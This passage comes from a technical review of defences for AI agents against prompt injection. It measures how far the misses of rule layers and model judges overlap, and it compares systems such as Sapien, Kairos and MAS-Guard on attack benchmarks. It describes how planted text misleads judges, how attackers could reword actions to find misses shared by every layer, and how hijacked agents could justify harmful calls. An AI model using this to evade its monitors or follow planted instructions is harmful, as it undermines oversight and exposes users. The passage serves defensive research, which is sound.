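where *P* is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, *g* = √(*p*₁ · *p*₂). If their errors are independent, then *P* = *p*₁ · *p*₂ = *g*², so *n* = 2. If both miss the same share of actions and always fail together, then *P* = *g*, so *n* = 1.

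The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same seven actions out of 560, or about 1.3%, which gives

*g* = √(0.134 · 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and *n* = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1.

Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 29 misses in common, or 5.2%, where independent errors would have given 1.1%. For them,

*n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

The second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer, while the rule layer was worth a whole one. The other pairs were similar. A complication is that a judge can also answer "review", which passes the action to a person, so Yang calculated everything twice:

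| Pair | *n* if "review" counts as caught | *n* if "review" counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |

How "review" answers are counted greatly affects the miss rates of individual judges. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the harmful actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if a human reviewer would have stopped all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer would have stopped none.

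Using judges from different companies added little independence. Yang added a DeepSeek model, and its errors overlapped with the other judges' errors about as much as theirs did with one another. The judges may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measures it, and concludes that the data can't settle the question.

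A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. When Yang gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss. But the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. By the same count, across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the original rule layer caught 86 missed actions in total, while adding the remaining judge caught 22.

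Stacking layers can increase false alarms, because any layer can stop a legitimate action. Two of the judges raised false alarms on 18 and 16 of 379 legitimate actions. Together they flagged between 18 and 34 of these actions (4.7% to 9.0%), depending on how many they both flagged. Overlap is an advantage here, because two false alarms on the same action interrupt the user only once.

### Limits of the result

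Yang's formal tests found no connection between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but they did not establish that the two fail independently. There were only seven shared misses. The evidence pools three sets of actions, all from Yang's own project, and the uncertainty ranges overlap within each set. On 558 risky shell commands collected by another team, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed 336 to 407. The misses of the rule layer and a judge on those commands were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

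In the set that covers cloud services and software deployment, which the default rules don't address, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Even when two layers' errors are independent, a layer with this miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions that the other layer misses.

The measure can even make a weak layer look better than it is. Yang also tried a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. If a judge misses 10%, and the list misses all of those actions too, the list adds nothing, yet *n* is

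ln 0.1 / ln √(0.857 · 0.1) ≈ 1.87.

Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. That minimum is 1.06 for the rule layer and the judge in the worked example, so their result of 2.1 is informative.

No attacker in this test adapted to the checks. An attacker who can keep rewording an action will look for the few versions that both layers miss, and how easy these are to find matters more than how rare they are. Nasr and colleagues had already found that combining several classifiers did not stop adaptive attacks.

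The layers also received only the proposed action, without the user's request, so the test measures how well they recognise dangerous actions, not unauthorised ones. The rules match text and do not use provenance. Yang did not test a check of provenance labels in code. Like the rules, such a check works without a model's judgement, so its errors might overlap little with a judge's. The overlap would probably grow if a language model inferred the labels, as it does for some arguments in PACT.

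### What a misled judge can permit

Under attack, it matters more how the system combines the verdicts. Let R be the set of calls that code permits, D the set that code leaves open, and J the set that the judge accepts. There are three simple ways to combine them:

| Arrangement | Calls permitted | If the judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | J | Every call |
| Code and judge must both agree | R ∩ J | R |
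| The judge decides what code leaves open | R ∪ (D ∩ J) | R ∪ D |

When a call needs approval from both the coded rules and the model judge, an attacker who fools the judge can make only the calls that the rules allow. The judge can't approve a legitimate call that the rules refuse, so a strict rule reduces utility as much as it would without the judge. Letting the judge decide cases that the rules don't settle recovers some of that utility, but an attacker who fools the judge can then get harmful calls approved too.

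### A judge that can only narrow the rules

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, require both to agree. As in Progent, a language model first writes a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. But this policy describes a whole sequence of calls, and conditions on later calls can refer to earlier results. For the mail to Ruth it could be:

`read_page(url=PAGE)@page . find_contact(name="Ruth")@contact . send_mail(to=PREDICATE(is_ruth), body=PREDICATE(is_summary))`

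The dots mean "then", and `@contact` stores the lookup's result. The condition `is_ruth` is ordinary code that compares the recipient with that stored result. It works as a provenance check because it specifies which call must have supplied the address. The condition `is_summary` uses a language model to judge whether the body of the mail faithfully summarizes the page.

Text on the page may mislead this judge. Ruth could then receive a false summary, but the agent still could not send the mail to anyone else or send a second one.

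For a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy, which the policy writer fills after the agent has fetched the list the user named. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated this decision to the list. An attacker who edits the list can therefore change the policy.

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, that every judge said yes, and that any gap filled from the attacker's text permitted everything. They then examined whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in applications such as GitHub and Notion, for which they wrote attacks that used the tools each task needed. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of permitted tools for each task:

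| Test | Attacks blocked: tool list (%) | Attacks blocked: Sapien (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8 | 93.2–95.2 |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4 | 64.6 |

These figures are stronger evidence than most attack success rates because they don't depend on a model resisting an injection, though they depend on the policy writer having understood the request. More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark worked through what the content meant, for example by putting false text in a file the agent was supposed to write.

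Because the test treats every judge as misled, it doesn't measure how many attacks the judges would stop, but it does show some of their drawbacks. One judge blocked a legitimate change to a rent payment because the user had called it a "standing order" and the bank's records listed it as a single payment. Overall, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. They also took much longer, averaging 66 to 144 seconds per task, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy.

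### A judge for the uncertain cases

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, give the judge more power. Their system runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks each file change or network request that would have an effect outside it. For each effect, code follows these steps:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources, and the destination may receive the data, Kairos releases it.
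3. Otherwise Kairos defers the effect to a judge, which can be a language model or a person.

Kairos can often hold a deferred effect while the agent continues. It writes file changes to a temporary copy and answers some network requests with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, for example when it fetches a page, the judge has to decide immediately.

Holding an effect can give the judge better evidence. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a setup guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Legitimate projects use such scripts too, so Kairos holds the change. When the script later runs, it tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the judge uses this evidence to discard the script as well.

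In the running example, suppose the operator has declared the address book a trusted source. Kairos would release the mail to Ruth and defer the redirected one. It would also defer Dora's invitation, since her address comes from a website. The judge could release the invitation because the user had mentioned that website. However, a mail to the wrong Ruth would never reach the judge, because the code would release it. If every mail needed the judge's approval, the judge could block this one.

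The judge's evidence includes untrusted text. If that text misleads the judge, it can release any action the code deferred, but not one that a rule refused. In the benchmark tests, the policies had no rules that refused actions, because Hempel and colleagues did not want their knowledge of the attacks to improve the result. The tests also used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge, the results were as follows (figures in per cent):

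| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 |
| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 |
| Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 |

A strict version that refused every deferred effect had about the same attack success rate but completed only 42.7% of tasks. The judge therefore recovered about half of the tasks without a measurable loss of security. This is good evidence that a judge can sort the uncertain cases under a fixed attack, though each configuration ran only once.

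AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos and about half the time without a defence. Most of the successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the planted item as authorised. Hempel and colleagues treat the 8.8% as a lower bound on the success rate of stronger adaptive attacks.

Holding effects also caused problems in AgentDyn's longer tasks. Without attacks, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks, almost as many as without a defence. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Later steps may depend on a change that Kairos then discards. Kairos also can't remove the stand-in reply from the agent's context and can only tell the agent that the effect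 never happened.

### Taking the strictest verdict

Some applications divide a task among several agents, for example one that queries a database and one that sends notifications. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, combine three groups of checks for such systems:

- **Local model checks** look for injections in the user's messages and in tool results, and for consequential actions that the user's intent doesn't support.
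- **Deterministic checks** cover which agents may send messages to each other, in what format, and with which capabilities. They do not track where values came from.
- **Semantic checks** use a language model to compare messages with a written description of each agent's role.

A check can block an event, ask the user, send feedback to the agent, or allow the event. If checks return different verdicts, the strictest one applies, so a misled model judge can't overturn a block made by a coded rule. This protection depends on the quality of the coded rules.

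Kachuee and colleagues measured what each group added across six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent:

| Checks in use | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| Deterministic only | 26.4 |
| Local model checks only | 7.8 |
| Local and semantic | 5.1 |
| All three | 4.8 |

The deterministic checks in MAS-Guard made almost no difference, and the final step from 5.1% to 4.8% is within the margin of error. Code can still be an effective way to stop attacks, since Sapien's rules blocked most of them even when every judge was misled. MAS-Guard's rules cover the structure of messages, and an attack can often use a permitted route and format, whereas Sapien's rules specify which recipient or file the user's task allows.

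The semantic checks helped even though they used the same language model as the local ones. In one case, a task about a quiz for one student grew into a request for the records of all students. The local checks allowed the request, but the semantic check blocked it because it went beyond the agent's role. Yang's judges all received the same question and the same evidence, which may be one reason their errors overlapped so much. A second judge might help more if it compares the action with something different.

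Kachuee and colleagues also ran FIDES, and the results suggest that origins and model judges can complement each other (attack success in per cent):

| Benchmark | No defence | FIDES | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (attacks that spread between agents) | 24.0 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| AgentLeak (privacy) | 23.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| ASB (several kinds of injection) | 44.6 | 39.3 | 13.2 |

ASB includes attacks in the user's own message, which FIDES would label trusted. Nobody measured how often both systems missed the same attack, so this is only weak evidence that combining them would work better. FIDES also reduced utility too much to meet the researchers' standard, which MAS-Guard met. None of these attacks were adapted to evade MAS-Guard.

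### Asking a model for evidence

ProvenanceGuard, the earlier example of a model asked to trace origins, leaves the decision to that model. She and colleagues divide its search for evidence into three stages:

1. The model checks whether the tool fits the subtask in the agent's plan.
2. It identifies the arguments that should come from the context and looks for evidence for each one. It leaves out text that the agent is supposed to compose.
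3. Without being told which action the agent proposed, it considers whether the context supports more than one action. If so, the system blocks the call.

The third stage could help with the wrong Ruth. If the address-book lookup returned two people named Ruth, the context would support an email to either one.

She and colleagues compared this procedure with a judge that received the same context and a definition of misalignment. The figures are averages over 11 language models, in per cent:

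| Measure | Ordinary judge | One prompt asking for evidence | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed: Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| Misaligned runs missed: WorkBench | 32.4 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Successful WorkBench runs interrupted | 31.2 | 36.8 | 13.0 |

Asking for evidence reduced misses, and splitting the work into stages also reduced interruptions. The gain was largest on Agent-SafetyBench, where She and colleagues had chosen cases with incomplete requests. On WorkBench, two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed slightly more with the three stages than as ordinary judges, though the difference could be due to chance.

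These results cover misunderstandings with no attacker involved. In an attack, ProvenanceGuard could accept a web page as the source of a recipient, because no rule in code forbids it. The first stage also relies on the agent's own plan, so a hijacked agent could list "send the summary to the auditor" as a subtask, and the mail tool would fit that subtask. A code check like PACT's could exclude the web page as a source of recipients before the model looks for evidence. The code would then handle forbidden sources, leaving unclear requests to the model.

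### Limiting what the judge reads

Developers can also protect a judge by withholding text from it. Sapien's judge receives only the strings it has to compare. A more general restriction is to give a judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results. The judge in the first version of Agent-Sentry worked roughly like this.

For the mail to Ruth, such a judge would receive the request, the agent's calls to read the page and look up Ruth, and the proposed mail. It would never read the planted passage directly, so the attacker could not use that passage to address the judge. Some of the attacker's text could still get through, because the agent writes the arguments after reading the page. The body of the mail is a summary of that page, to which a hijacked agent could add a false justification.

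The restriction also removes evidence the judge needs. The judge can tell that the agent looked up Ruth but not which address came back, so an email to her real address and one to a plausible false address may look the same. Xiao's proposition describes this situation, in which no judge can be right about both emails. The judge also could not check whether the summary is faithful, or whether an action is on the user's to-do list.

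Code can replace some of the missing evidence. Kairos tells its judge where each value came from, for example that an account number came from a file and not from the user's message. Hempel and colleagues state the origin instead of calling the value "untrusted", because a language model tends to treat that word as a verdict. Kairos also shows its judge the untrusted text, but a harness could supply only the origins. It could then tell a restricted judge that the redirected mail's address came from the page. The judge would still be unable to evaluate the to-do list, because that depends on the list's contents.

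Extra text can improve a judge's test results by revealing the answer. Yang normally withheld the short, human-written description of each action because it often named the threat. When the DeepSeek judge received the descriptions for the cloud-services set, its misses fell from five of 87 to none and its false alarms from 22.4% to 8.6%. In a real deployment, the agent would probably write any such description, and a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as routine maintenance.
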